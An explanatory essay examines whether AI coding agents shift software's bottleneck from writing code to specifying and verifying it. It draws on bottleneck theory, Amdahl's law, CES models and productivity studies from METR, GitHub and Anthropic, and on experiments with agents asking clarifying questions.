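# Whether AI automation moves the bottleneck from building to specifying and testing

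## What it means for a bottleneck to move

A bottleneck, or binding constraint, is the step in a process where extra capacity would raise final output most. Extra capacity anywhere else does little. In software, design, mathematics and science, AI has made it much easier to generate a candidate, such as a piece of code, a design, a proof or a molecule. People still have to decide what they want before a candidate is generated, and check the result before they can use it. Many engineers and researchers now hold that these two jobs limit how quickly usable work gets done. Others reply that they always did, or that the limit is something else. The dispute also matters for AI safety, because a new AI model is itself a candidate, and its developers must find out what it does before people rely on it.

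### One product, step by step

A clinic manager, for example, might want patients to book their own appointments online because the receptionists spend every morning on the phone. That request is too vague to build from. It leaves open whether a parent may book for a child, and what happens if two people pick the same slot in the same second. The answers go into a specification, a statement of what the product must do that is precise enough to build from and to check against. One line might read, "The app shall list every free appointment in the next fourteen days and shall never give the same one to two patients."

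Building comes next. A developer writes the program or gives the specification to a coding agent, an AI system that writes, runs and edits code over many steps with little supervision. Either way, this produces a pull request, a proposed change that is reviewed before it joins the main code. The reviewer, traditionally a colleague, looks for mistakes, security holes and code that will be hard to understand later. Automated tests then run the program, make thousands of simulated bookings and compare the results with the specification. Most of this reviewing and testing is verification, which means checking that the product meets its specification.

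No patient has used the app yet. When a few patients try it, the clinic is doing validation, which means checking that the product serves the people or purpose it is for. If they get stuck, the team goes back to the specification. Otherwise, someone with the authority approves the release, and patients either book with the app or keep telephoning. The output that matters to the clinic is the number of patients who get an appointment without a telephone call. Lines of code and pull requests matter only to the extent that they raise that number. The clinic's evaluation capacity is the amount of trustworthy checking it can do in a given period, which depends on the reviewers, test tools, volunteer patients and hours available.

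### Finding the bottleneck

Suppose the clinic has one developer, who needs two weeks to build a feature, and one reviewer, who can review two features a week. Building is the bottleneck, and a second developer would double the output. If a coding agent cuts the building time to a day, the team can build five features a week but release only two. Adding a second agent wouldn't change that, but adding a second reviewer would raise releases to four a week. The bottleneck has moved to review. A team can find its bottleneck by adding capacity at one step and seeing whether final output rises.

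Kuo, Lim and Meerkov (1996), in *Bottlenecks in serial production lines*, formally defined the bottleneck in a factory as the machine where a small change in speed would most change the performance of the whole line. If Y is final output and c_i is the capacity of step i, the bottleneck is the step with the largest ∂Y/∂c_i. (To compare steps fairly, capacity changes need a common unit, such as percentage increase or money spent.) Kuo and colleagues acknowledged that these derivatives can't be measured on a running line or calculated efficiently. They instead identified the bottleneck indirectly, using how often each machine is blocked, with nowhere to put its finished parts, or starved, with nothing to work on.

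Roser, Nakano and Tanaka (2003), in *Comparison of Bottleneck Detection Methods for AGV Systems*, simulated a factory with three machines and three automatic carts that carried parts between them. Speeding up the carts increased output more than speeding up the busiest machine, even though that machine was active 80% of the time, against 66% for the carts. The factory initially finished one part every 80.5 seconds. Doubling the speed of the carts reduced this to 69.5 seconds, while cutting the busiest machine's working time by a third reduced it only to 79.5, a change too small to tell apart from chance. The bottleneck also shifted from one moment to the next, since a machine that broke down could hold up everything else for a while. A claim that a bottleneck has moved is therefore a claim about averages over a longer period.

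The answer can also depend on which output one measures. Glasserman and Wang (1999), in *Fill-Rate Bottlenecks in Production-Inventory Networks*, modelled a plant whose three stations were busy 60%, 90% and 75% of the time, and measured the share of orders shipped on time. Cutting the busiest station's load by five percentage points raised that share from 93.0% to 93.8%, while the same cut at the least busy station raised it to 95.2%. Job times at the least busy station varied widely, and the occasional long job made orders late. If they had instead measured the highest rate of production the plant could sustain, the busiest station would have been the bottleneck. Likewise, for the clinic, features released per month and days from request to release may have different bottlenecks.

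### Queues and complaints

Experiments of this kind are rare in working organisations. The usual evidence is that pull requests wait longer for review than they used to, or that developers say review holds them up. Both deserve some weight, but less than they tend to get.

Queue lengths in the simulated factory did not show where the bottleneck was, because each buffer had room for only one part and was empty almost all the time. Limiting the number of open pull requests can hide a software team's bottleneck in the same way. Long queues can also mislead, because some of the waiting work may be worth little. Anthropic, the AI company, found that 27% of its engineers' AI-assisted work would not have been done without AI. According to a 2026 essay on O'Reilly's website, part of this was work nobody had thought important enough to do, and it now takes up reviewers' time. Clearing that part of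 a queue would add little to final output.

A shortage can also result from growth. McCulloch and Zileviciute (2017), in *Is Electricity Supply a Binding Constraint to Economic Growth in Developing Countries?*, note that Tanzania's economy grew by more than 7% a year with an electrification rate of only 24%, and that growth raises the demand for power. Similarly, a software team that doubles its output will keep its reviewers busier, whether or not review limits that output.

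Economists have long worried about complaints as well, because surveys that ask firms to name their obstacles are cheap and popular. Lippolis (2022), in *Diagnostics for Industrialisation*, reviews the reasons for doubt. A firm's answers about one obstacle partly reflect how confident it feels in general. Managers may also ask for whatever would benefit them, such as cheaper electricity, at the expense of everyone else. And surveys reach only the firms that exist. Economists call this the camel and hippo problem, because a survey of desert animals would include camels but miss the hippos that could not live there for lack of water. Similarly, a survey of software teams would miss a clinic that gave up on its app because nobody could specify it. Still, Lippolis cites evidence that the obstacles firms name vary with objective measures of those obstacles, so complaints are a reasonable place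 to start.

Lippolis gives four signs of a binding constraint for cases where nobody can run the experiment, drawn from earlier work by Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner: its shadow price (the value of one more unit) is high, changes in it produce large changes in the objective, people try to get around it, and those who need least of it do best. If code review is the bottleneck, companies should be willing to pay heavily for reviewers' time, output should fall when a reviewer leaves, developers should be merging code unread, and teams whose work needs little review should be pulling ahead. The second sign is the add-capacity test again, but it uses a chance change in staffing instead of an experiment.

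### Meeting the specification and failing the users

In 1984 the software engineer Barry Boehm summarized verification as the question "am I building the product right?" and validation as "am I building the right product?", as quoted in GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems*. NASA's systems engineering handbook makes the same distinction. Verification gives evidence that the product meets every "shall" statement in its specification. Validation confirms that the product works as its users expect in the setting where they will use it, if possible with those users operating it. The handbook warns that systems sometimes pass verification but fail validation, which can lead to redesign or even cancellation.

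The booking app could easily fail this way. Suppose it lists every free appointment, never double-books and passes all its tests, but requires a smartphone to register because the specification called for one. Patients without smartphones still have to phone, and those with smartphones take the best slots before the lines open. The receptionists are as busy as ever, and their callers have fewer appointments to choose from. Comparing the code with the specification will not reveal the problem, because the fault is in the specification.

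Real booking systems have failed people in similar ways. In *Equity in access through a digital hospital appointment system*, registration staff at a hospital in Türkiye describe a system that suits patients who are at ease with computers, have relatives to help and can travel easily, while older patients often cannot book without a family member. *Investigating Patient Use and Experience of Online Appointment Booking in Primary Care* found that many patients did not know they could book online, although every practice in the study offered it. To register, patients commonly had to collect a paper form from the practice and return it with identification. *Under-served groups' perspectives on mitigating digital exclusion within healthcare* reports that receptionists in North East England told some patients who came to the surgery to make an appointment that they had to telephone or go online.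 These accounts do not establish how common such failures are or whether the software met its specification, but flawless code would not have prevented any of them.

### Goldratt and Brooks

The practice of looking for one limiting step, and expecting it to move, comes from manufacturing. Eliyahu Goldratt, a physicist who became a management writer, popularised it as the theory of constraints in *The Goal* (1984), a novel about a struggling factory. According to *A Guide to Implementing the Theory of Constraints (TOC)*, later editions made the five steps of his method explicit. The steps are to identify the constraint, get as much out of it as possible without buying more capacity, make everything else fit in with it, add capacity to it, and start again once it no longer binds, because something else now does. The last step is needed because the bottleneck moves. The third implies that a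 team with one overloaded reviewer should build less, even though coding agents make it easy to build more. A constraint can also be a policy, as Kettering University's *5 Steps to Understanding and Applying the Theory of Constraints* explains. If the clinic allows new releases only on the first Monday of the month, neither faster agents nor more reviewers will get a feature out before then.

The classic text for software is *No Silver Bullet* (1986) by Frederick Brooks, a computer scientist at the University of North Carolina. It divides the difficulties of software into accidental ones, which come from the tools of the day, and essential ones, which come from the nature of the product. Putting a finished idea into a programming language is accidental work. The hard part, in his view, is "the specification, design, and testing of this conceptual construct". Better tools had reduced accidental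 difficulties before, and most observers credited high-level programming languages with at least a fivefold gain in productivity. Brooks thought too little accidental work remained for another gain of that size, because he believed conceptual work already took most of the time. If accidental work is a share s of all effort and a new tool eliminates it, productivity rises by a factor of 1/(1 − s), so a tenfold gain requires s to be at least nine-tenths.

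In the same paper, he expected little from AI, because the hard thing about software is "deciding what one wants to say, not saying it". He expected only slightly more from proving programs correct, since even a perfect proof establishes only that a program meets its specification.

Brooks's arithmetic doesn't show that coding was never the bottleneck, though people now cite him for that claim. A tool that removed half of all effort would still double output, though this is far short of a tenfold gain. He also didn't measure what share of effort each kind of work took. Brooks held that no client can fully specify a modern software product before trying some versions of it, which is why he recommended rapid prototypes. If he was right, faster building may also make specification easier, even though specification seems to come first. The clinic can have five rough booking apps by Friday and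 let patients find fault with them.

### Four answers

One answer is that the constraint has moved from building to specifying and checking. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), which describes security software that coding agents wrote with machine-checked proofs, concludes that when verified code is easy to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifying it correctly and reviewing it against the relevant standard. Marc Brooker, a senior engineer at Amazon's cloud business, gives a broader list in SE Radio's *Marc Brooker on Spec-Driven AI Dev* (2026): requirements, design, testing and validation. According to the O'Reilly essay, Fiona Fung, a director of engineering for Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, said in June 2026 that writing code rarely slows her team any more, and that verification, code review and security now do. These engineers are well placed to know, but their accounts are testimony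 and have the same weaknesses as any other complaint. *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) explicitly takes the shift as a premise.

On a second view, the bottleneck was always outside coding. After quoting Fung, the O'Reilly essay concludes that the speed of writing code was never the limit. Writers often combine the two views. InfoQ's *AI Coding Assistants Haven't Sped up Delivery* reports that Leonardo Stern, an engineer at the travel company Agoda, invokes Brooks to argue that coding was never the real bottleneck, but also holds that the bottleneck has shifted to specification and verification. Taken strictly, these claims contradict each other, since a bottleneck that was never in coding cannot have shifted away from it.

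Others expect the shortage of checking to end as AI takes over that work too. *Skills for the future software profession* (2026), which grew out of a roundtable, reports that AI has largely automated the search for proofs that programs are correct. In *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents*, the reviewer reads only a formal specification of about 25 lines instead of the whole program, and a small trusted checker verifies the proof. In both papers, someone must still judge whether the specification captures what people want, even when an AI agent has drafted it from documents and old code, as *Skills for the future software profession* describes. Automation could therefore end the shortage of verification but leave this validation as scarce as before, unless AI systems also become trustworthy judges of what people want.

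The last possibility is that the constraint lies in demand, computing power or coordination. The clinic may have no use for a sixth feature, its agents and tests may use up the computing budget, or its people may be unable to agree. Stern argues that communication, once an overhead to keep down, is becoming the work itself, and that five people can agree on what they intend in a way that fifteen typically cannot. The boundary between this answer and the second is blurry. The O'Reilly essay's list of the real limits on shipping software includes two forms of checking, design reviews and quality assurance, alongside infrastructure and release processes.

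The add-capacity test separates the four answers, at least in principle.

| Where the constraint lies | More building capacity, before coding agents | More building capacity, now | More specifying and checking, now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved to specifying and checking | Output rises | Little change | Output rises |
| There all along | Little change | Little change | Output rises |
| Moved, but will pass | Output rises | Little change | Output rises, by less as AI takes over the checking |
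| Elsewhere | Could go either way | Little change | Little change |

The first two answers differ only about the past, and we can't go back to 2021 and add programmers to see whether output rises. But coding agents had a similar effect, because they increased the capacity to build. If building used to be the constraint, final output should have jumped when coding agents arrived and kept rising until another step became the constraint.

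## How much of a coding speed-up reaches finished software

Coding agents can serve as that test only if they made building much faster. The size of the speed-up is hard to measure, and the early experiments gave conflicting results on whether there was one.

### How much faster coding became

Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, timed 96 Google engineers on a complex programming task. They estimated that three AI features cut the time needed by about 21%, with a wide margin of error. At METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) got the opposite result in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They had 16 developers complete 246 tasks in mature projects the developers had worked on for five years on average, and randomly chose for each task whether to allow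 AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers had expected it to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%.

That slowdown occurred with the tools of early 2025, mainly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet in a code editor. The developers' misjudgement is more relevant today, because much of the later evidence is people's estimates of their own speed.

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had also taken part in the first trial needed 18% less time with AI, and the newcomers 4% less, but both confidence intervals include a slowdown of 9%. In February, METR (2026) explained why it no longer trusts this design. Many developers refused to join because they would have to do half of their tasks without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did join held back some tasks for the same reason. One admitted to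 avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Developers who ran several agents at once had trouble saying how long each task took. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

These problems mainly hide the cases where AI helps most, so METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than its raw figures, but it doesn't say by how much. The refusals show that developers value the tools, but they are weaker evidence that the tools make work faster, since the developers in the first trial also thought AI was helping.

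Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. Speed and value can differ because AI changes which tasks people take on. For example, a researcher can build an interactive dashboard much faster than before, even if the project hardly needs one.

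METR has doubts about these answers too. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied. Its own staff, who know about the earlier misjudgement, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. Seven respondents claimed gains of tenfold or more. METR could inspect the work of two of them and was confident that both were overstating. Respondents also recalled a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025, when Becker and colleagues were measuring a slowdown, though in different people.

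Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter as in 2024. By May, its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the merged code. Anthropic warns that lines of code measure quantity and almost certainly overstate the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was about four times as much output as without AI, which Anthropic also considers somewhat high.

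*Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026) reports, from the prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing, that each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Montoro notes that the company does not say what counts as a contribution, so part of the jump from eight to 45 may come from a different way of counting.

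Building software now takes less time, and probably much less where people use agents most. Anthropic says human code review has become a new bottleneck as a result, which it calls a sign of Amdahl's law.

### Amdahl's law

The law comes from computing, where it limits how much a faster component can speed up a whole program. If a share s of the work becomes k times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

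1 / [(1 − s) + s/k].

Suppose a feature for the clinic's booking app takes ten working days, three for coding and seven for everything else. Doubling the speed of coding saves a day and a half, which makes the whole job 1.18 times as fast. Coding ten times as fast cuts the job to 7.3 days, making it 1.37 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the other seven days would remain, so faster coding can make the job at most 10/7, or about 1.43, times as fast. Brooks used the same arithmetic, with s as the share of work that is accidental.

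The limit of 1.43 holds only if the other work still takes seven days. That work might take less time if rough prototypes replace some meetings, or more because somebody has to review the extra code. The law also holds only if each feature needs coding and other work in fixed proportions, but a team that can produce code very quickly might choose a different mix. For instance, it could build three versions and keep the best instead of discussing one design for a week. Economists account for such choices with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of another.

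### How a gain passes from one step to the next

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, model software as a series of layers. Lines of code go into files, and files into commits, which are bundles of related changes that a developer records together. Commits go into pull requests, pull requests into projects, and projects into releases, the numbered versions of a finished product. At each layer, the output x of the layer below combines with the effort e that goes into the current one, such as reviewing and design decisions. The result is

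y = [αx^ρ + (1 − α)e^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ,

where α is a weight between 0 and 1. Economists call this a CES function, for constant elasticity of substitution. When σ is close to zero, code without review is about as useful as a left shoe without a right one. When σ is above 1, an abundance of code can largely make up for scarce review.

Now suppose AI multiplies x by A and people's effort e does not change. The new output is [αA^ρx^ρ + (1 − α)e^ρ]^(1/ρ). Demirer and colleagues call the ratio of this to the old output the pass-through. The expression becomes simpler with θ = αx^ρ / [αx^ρ + (1 − α)e^ρ]. This θ has a plain meaning: when x rises by 1%, y rises by about θ%. The ratio of new output to old is then

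G = [θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ).

Suppose AI produces eight times as much code, θ is 0.5 and σ is 0.25. Then ρ is −3, and 8^(−3) is about 0.002. That makes G = 0.501^(−1/3), or about 1.26, so eight times as much code yields 26% more output at the next layer. If a second, identical layer follows, 1.26 replaces A and G falls to 1.10. With σ = 1 the formula becomes A^θ, and the same eightfold increase gives 2.83 after one layer and 1.68 after two.

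When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so A^ρ shrinks towards zero as A grows. The gain therefore approaches a ceiling of (1 − θ)^(1/ρ), however much code AI produces. The ceiling depends heavily on σ, as the results for one layer with θ = 0.5 show.

| σ | Twice as much code | Eight times as much | Unlimited code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.21 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.78 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 1.39 | 2.37 | 8 |
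| 1 | 1.41 | 2.83 | No ceiling |

At σ = 0.25, doubling the code achieves about four-fifths of the possible gain, so further increases add little. The row for σ = 0.5 gives the same results as Amdahl's law for a job in which AI speeds up half of the work.

The model also implies that a tool increases final output more if it helps at a later layer. A gain in writing code passes through five more layers before release, compared with only two for a gain in producing pull requests. A modest improvement in review could therefore increase final output more than a much larger one in coding.

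### Commits and releases on GitHub

In MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*, Demirer says developers report finishing in minutes what used to take them a whole day. To find out how much of this speed-up reaches users, Demirer and colleagues studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for hosting software projects. They compared three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; interactive agents, which write and edit code while the developer watches; and autonomous agents, which work on a task alone and then submit a pull request.

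The developers chose when to adopt a tool, which makes a fair comparison difficult. People often try something new at the start of a busy period, so a naive comparison would credit the tool with the extra work. Demirer and colleagues therefore paired each adopter with a similarly active developer who had opened a pull request on the same date one year earlier. They went back a year because many apparent non-users in 2025 were probably using AI in private. They then compared each person's output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption with their average over the 11 weeks before it.

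As a check, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on two products without AI, GitHub Pro (a paid subscription) and Docker (which packages software so that it runs the same way on different machines). Adopters of both became much more active at first, but the surge faded within about five weeks. The analysis found no lasting effect from GitHub Pro and a 23% increase in commits from Docker, which may reflect a real benefit. Interactive coding agents raised commits by 109%, so most of that increase would remain even if the whole Docker effect were an artefact of timing.

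The gains shrink on the way to a release.

| Increase after adoption | Lines of code | Commits | Pull requests | Projects worked on | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | 228% | 36% | 11% | 14% | 10% |
| Interactive agents | 741% | 109% | 65% | 26% | 20% |
| Autonomous agents | 658% | 34% | 72% | 14% | Not measured |

Together, the three generations raised commits by about 180%, projects by 50% and releases by 30%. Autonomous agents break the downward pattern at pull requests, presumably because they open pull requests themselves. They cannot publish releases, so they have no figure in the last column. The figure for interactive agents is an average, and results varied widely between products. People who adopted Claude Code published 29% more releases, while adopters of GitHub's interactive agent and OpenAI's Codex published about as many as before.

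AI may write long-winded code in which each line is worth little, and this could explain part of the drop from lines to commits. It can't explain the drop from commits to releases, because a release counts once however long its code is. Developers also didn't split their work into smaller commits, since the number of lines per commit did not fall.

Demirer and colleagues estimated σ from the autocomplete results alone. Autocomplete helps only with typing code, so its effect on lines of code can stand in for A. They found that θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25 best reproduced the gains at the five later layers. They call this evidence suggestive, which seems right, because the estimate fits two numbers to five data points from a 2022 tool and assumes that every layer works alike.

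With these values, even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only about 9%. Interactive agents raised them by 20%, so they must do more than increase the amount of code. Demirer and colleagues find a similar excess for files, commits and pull requests, and conclude that agents also help directly with the later steps. If they are right, less of the speed-up should be lost between code and release as agents take on more of the process.

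The release figures exclude developers who had published nothing in the 11 weeks before adoption, which is most of the sample. Someone who ships a first product with the help of an agent therefore does not count. The developers who remain may also differ from the rest. Interactive agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers but by only 62% among the most active, so some of the decline could come from the change in who is counted. Demirer and colleagues found the same decline across levels of activity, which makes this less of a concern. Releases are also a crude unit, because a version with ten new features counts the same as a version with one.

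Demirer and colleagues acknowledge further limits. They could judge quality only indirectly, through app-store ratings and downloads. Total early use of new apps in those stores did not rise. Their data leave out software companies build for internal use. The sample ends in December 2025, when the tools were still improving. Among the earliest adopters of Claude Code, the effect on commits rose sharply after Anthropic released its Opus 4.5 model that November.

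Releases did rise, which counts against the strict claim that coding was never a constraint. But they rose far less than the amount of code, so most of the limit must now lie in later steps or in demand. The study doesn't show which later step it is, because nobody measured the effect of adding reviewers or testers.

### Inferring research output from code

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, reached a much higher figure in July 2026. He started from Anthropic's eightfold rise in code and estimated how much more its researchers accomplished as a result. He counts an uplift of 2 as being as good as having every researcher work twice as fast at everything. He concluded that coding agents alone had probably given Anthropic an uplift of more than 2, and his central estimate was 2.5.

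Kwa also uses a CES function, but his two inputs are coding and all the other work of a researcher. He assumes that coding took half of researchers' time before AI (β = 0.5) and that AI speeds up nothing else. Researchers can move their time to wherever it is most useful. If AI makes an hour of coding g times as productive, the uplift U is

U = [βg^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1)),

and the amount of code rises by a factor of

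M = g^σ / U^(σ−1).

Anthropic publishes M but not g. Kwa sets M to 8 and solves the two equations for U at different values of σ. At σ = 1, U equals M^β, which with β = 0.5 is √8, or about 2.83. For σ between 0.5 and 2, U stays within 3% of that value.

The answer varies so little because two different situations can both produce eight times as much code. In one, AI has made coding more than 20 times as fast, but other work limits researchers' progress, so they spend little time on code and use the hours they save elsewhere. In the other, coding is only about five times as fast, but code substitutes so well for other work that researchers do little else. In both cases, the uplift is a little below 3.

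The same equations put a lower limit on σ. If coding and other work had to go together in fixed proportions (σ = 0), an eightfold rise in code would be impossible. Code could at most double, because researchers could at most double their other work by giving up coding entirely. At σ = 0.3, they would have to code 114 times as fast and spend only 3.5% of their time on it, which Kwa finds implausible. He thinks it reasonable to assume that they code less than 23 times as fast and spend more than 17% of their time on it, which implies that σ is at least about 0.5.

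Kwa then drops the assumption that all code is alike. AI probably speeds up throwaway scripts more than the code for an expensive experiment, and those scripts are worth less per line. Without that assumption, the uplift falls to between 2.33 and 2.66.

Anthropic's own estimate looked lower at first. Its April 2026 report on the Mythos Preview model, quoted by Kwa, put the acceleration in overall AI progress "well short of" a doubling. That progress also depends on computing power, so both estimates could be right. By early November, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026), the company said it was close to its threshold for drastically faster progress.

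### Why the two estimates differ

The different values of σ explain little of the gap. Demirer and colleagues arrive at 0.25 and Kwa at 0.5 or more, but their numbers describe different trade-offs. Demirer and colleagues' σ concerns code and the effort of turning it into a release, while Kwa's concerns coding and everything else a researcher does. Changing σ also makes little difference to Kwa's result. With σ = 0.25 in his equations, eight times as much code still implies an uplift of about 2.5. The problem with using 0.25 there is that researchers would have to code about 270 times as fast and spend 1.5% of their time coding.

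More importantly, Demirer and colleagues hold human effort at the later steps fixed, while Kwa lets people move the time AI saves into other work. Suppose that σ is 0.25, code and other work start with equal weight, and AI supplies unlimited code. With effort fixed, output rises by a factor of 1.26. If people put all their former coding time into the other work, output rises by a factor of 2.52, twice as much, because the work that limits output gets twice as many hours. In the clinic's case, the developer whose two-week job now takes a day is idle for the rest of the fortnight in Demirer and colleagues' model, but becomes another reviewer in Kwa's.

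Neither assumption is quite believable. Demirer and colleagues call theirs a significant simplification, made because the full problem has no neat solution. If developers did shift their time towards review and releases still rose so little, code must be an even poorer substitute for that work than σ = 0.25 implies, other things being equal. Kwa assumes that people divide their time in whatever way best advances research, but he suspects that some write more code than they should because it has become fun.

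The studies also measure different outcomes in different settings. The GitHub study uses releases, which are a crude measure but can be observed. Kwa estimates research value, which is closer to what an AI company cares about, but he infers it from the amount of code, reasoning that people would not produce so much if it were not worth their time. Many of the GitHub developers work on open-source projects only now and then, while Anthropic employs full-time researchers and gives them its newest models early.

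That inference weakens if much of the new code is barely useful. Kwa gives examples from METR, where people built a tool to draw the dependencies between a project's tasks and redid a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check. The 27% of AI-assisted work that Anthropic's engineers would otherwise have skipped may include a good deal of such low-value work. In a CES function with a low σ, additional code already adds less and less value, but the function may still overstate that value.

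Long-winded code causes a similar problem. In METR's first trial, the ten developers who worked both with and without AI added somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task when they could use it. Kwa takes 1.83 as a rough midpoint. Dividing by that figure reduces Anthropic's eightfold rise to 4.4-fold, and the uplift falls to between 1.84 and 2.08. Kwa doubts that the true correction is much larger than twofold, because AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code when output per person was 2.5 times its old level, and output per person has more than tripled since then.

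Nate Rush, who worked on the METR trial, also finds a doubling plausible but thinks Kwa relies too much on one number. He argues that if AI code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value, Anthropic may have only about 2.5 times as much real code. In the simplest version of Kwa's model, that would mean an uplift of about 1.6.

The GitHub study is better evidence of how much finished software people get, because it counts output at the end of the process. Kwa's note is more useful for judging what an organisation might gain if it quickly moved people to the work that AI has made the bottleneck.

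### From eightfold to 45-fold

Kwa's estimate barely depends on σ only because Anthropic's figure for M happened to be 8. He shows that, near σ = 1, the effect of σ on the logarithm of the uplift is proportional to (ln M)²/2 − ln M, which is zero when M is e² (about 7.4) and still tiny at 8. At 45, the figure in Anthropic's prospectus, the effect is about forty times as large.

The results below for an eightfold coding speed-up are Kwa's. Those for a 45-fold speed-up come from the same equations, still assuming that coding used to take half of researchers' time.

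| σ | Uplift if code rises 8-fold | Time spent coding | Uplift if code rises 45-fold | Time spent coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.75 | 17% | 3.7 | 4% |
| 1 | 2.83 | 50% | 6.7 | 50% |
| 2 | 2.91 | 83% | 12.2 | 96% |

With a 45-fold increase in code, the amount of code is no longer enough to determine the uplift. The uplift could be 3.7 if researchers code about 550 times as fast as before but spend almost no time coding, or 12.2 if they spend almost all their time on it. Code quality is also less certain than with an eightfold increase. Kwa warns that if coding becomes fast enough, researchers may not have time to read what AI writes, and the code may become more bloated as a result.

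Anthropic could narrow the range by measuring how its researchers spend their time, as Kwa suggests. If they still spend at least 17% of it coding, σ must be at least about 0.68 and the uplift at least 4.8, assuming a line of code is worth as much as it was in 2024.

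## Specifying what to build

A developer who spends less time coding can spend more time working out what the code should do. At the clinic, that work might begin with one line from the manager: "Let patients cancel appointments online."

### From a request to acceptance criteria

Somebody has to find out what the request is for. The manager may want fewer missed appointments, the receptionists fewer calls, and the doctors enough notice to fill a gap. These aims conflict. Doctors would like two days' notice, but a patient who wakes up with a fever can't give it, and may not turn up if the app doesn't allow a late cancellation. Someone with authority over the appointment book has to set the notice period, say at four hours. The specification also has to cover edge cases, the unusual situations that a short request leaves out, such as a patient cancelling just as a receptionist is moving the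 same appointment.

The team writes the answers down as acceptance criteria, the conditions a feature must meet before the clinic accepts it. One might read, "If a patient cancels at least four hours ahead, the app must free the slot within one minute." A tester can check that, unlike "Cancelling should be easy." Small choices of wording matter too. *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (2026), which sets out 40 practices for writing specifications, describes a team that writes "must" instead of "should" because a coding agent may treat "should" as optional.

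Specifications have bugs too. O'Reilly's *The Right Amount of Spec for Agentic Development* warns that even a careful specification can contradict itself, or cover the normal case but omit what happens when something fails halfway. In the open-source project whenwords, an agent writes the code from a specification and a set of tests. According to *The Spec-Driven Development Triangle* (2026), a user noticed that one of the tests contradicted the specification's rounding rule.

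### Ten open choices

Suppose the manager skips all this and gives a coding agent only the one line. That line leaves at least ten choices open: how late a patient may cancel, whether a late cancellation counts as a missed appointment, whether a parent may cancel for a child, whether the patient must give a reason, whether cancelling one visit in a course of treatment cancels the rest, who gets the freed slot, whether the doctor gets a message, whether the patient gets one, whether the patient can undo the cancellation, and how long the clinic keeps a record of it.

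If the agent guesses each choice correctly 90% of the time, and the guesses are independent, it gets all ten right with probability 0.9^10, or about 35%. To get all ten right 90% of the time, it would have to guess each one correctly about 99% of the time. With 90% accuracy per guess, an agent that asks about k of the choices gets everything right with probability 0.9^(10−k), which is 59% after five questions and reaches 90% only after nine.

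This arithmetic is probably too pessimistic. Real choices are related, so an agent that understands why the clinic wants the feature will tend to get several right at once. Some choices also don't matter, because the manager would accept any sensible answer. If only four of the ten matter, the chance of success without asking rises to 66%. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) has the agent estimate, before each step, whether a real user would accept any valid option or probably has an unstated preference. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how much missing details matter by removing them from tasks, running agents on the 285 resulting variants, and sorting the variants by how much the outcome changed.

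### Experiments with missing details

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problem reports from open-source projects, each with tests that check a fix. A language model shortened the reports, removing many code snippets and error messages. Agents then worked from the full report, the short one, or the short one with a simulated user who had the full report and could answer questions.

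When the instructions required agents to ask questions, success rose by up to 74% compared with the short report alone. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate with full reports, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%. But many agents didn't ask when they had the choice. Claude Sonnet 4 asked nothing about 44% of the shortened reports when told only that it could ask if anything was unclear, and nothing about 18% when told that questions were critical to success. Qwen 3 Coder, which is similarly capable at programming, never asked. Llama, given the same strong encouragement, asked about nearly every report, including 93% of those that were already complete.

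The shortened reports were vaguer than most real ones, and real users may be less patient than a simulated one. *Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, removed details more selectively from 700 reports, and the success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%. The researchers then trained a small model to ask questions before the coding agent started. On 500 reports, this brought the success rate to 36.8%, about 88% of the rate with full details. The small model matched GPT-5 as a questioner while asking an average of 3.0 questions per task instead of 5.1. Extra questions often didn't help, partly because users can describe what they see on the screen but not the program's internal state.

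In these experiments, the main obstacle was getting agents to ask for missing information. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested this. Annotators hid three to five essential facts in each of 300 coding and database tasks, such as how fast a pit stop must be to count as "quick". The agent could question a simulated colleague at any point. Four leading models solved 67–85% of the coding tasks in at least one of three attempts when given all the facts, but 1–9% when they had to decide for themselves whether to ask.

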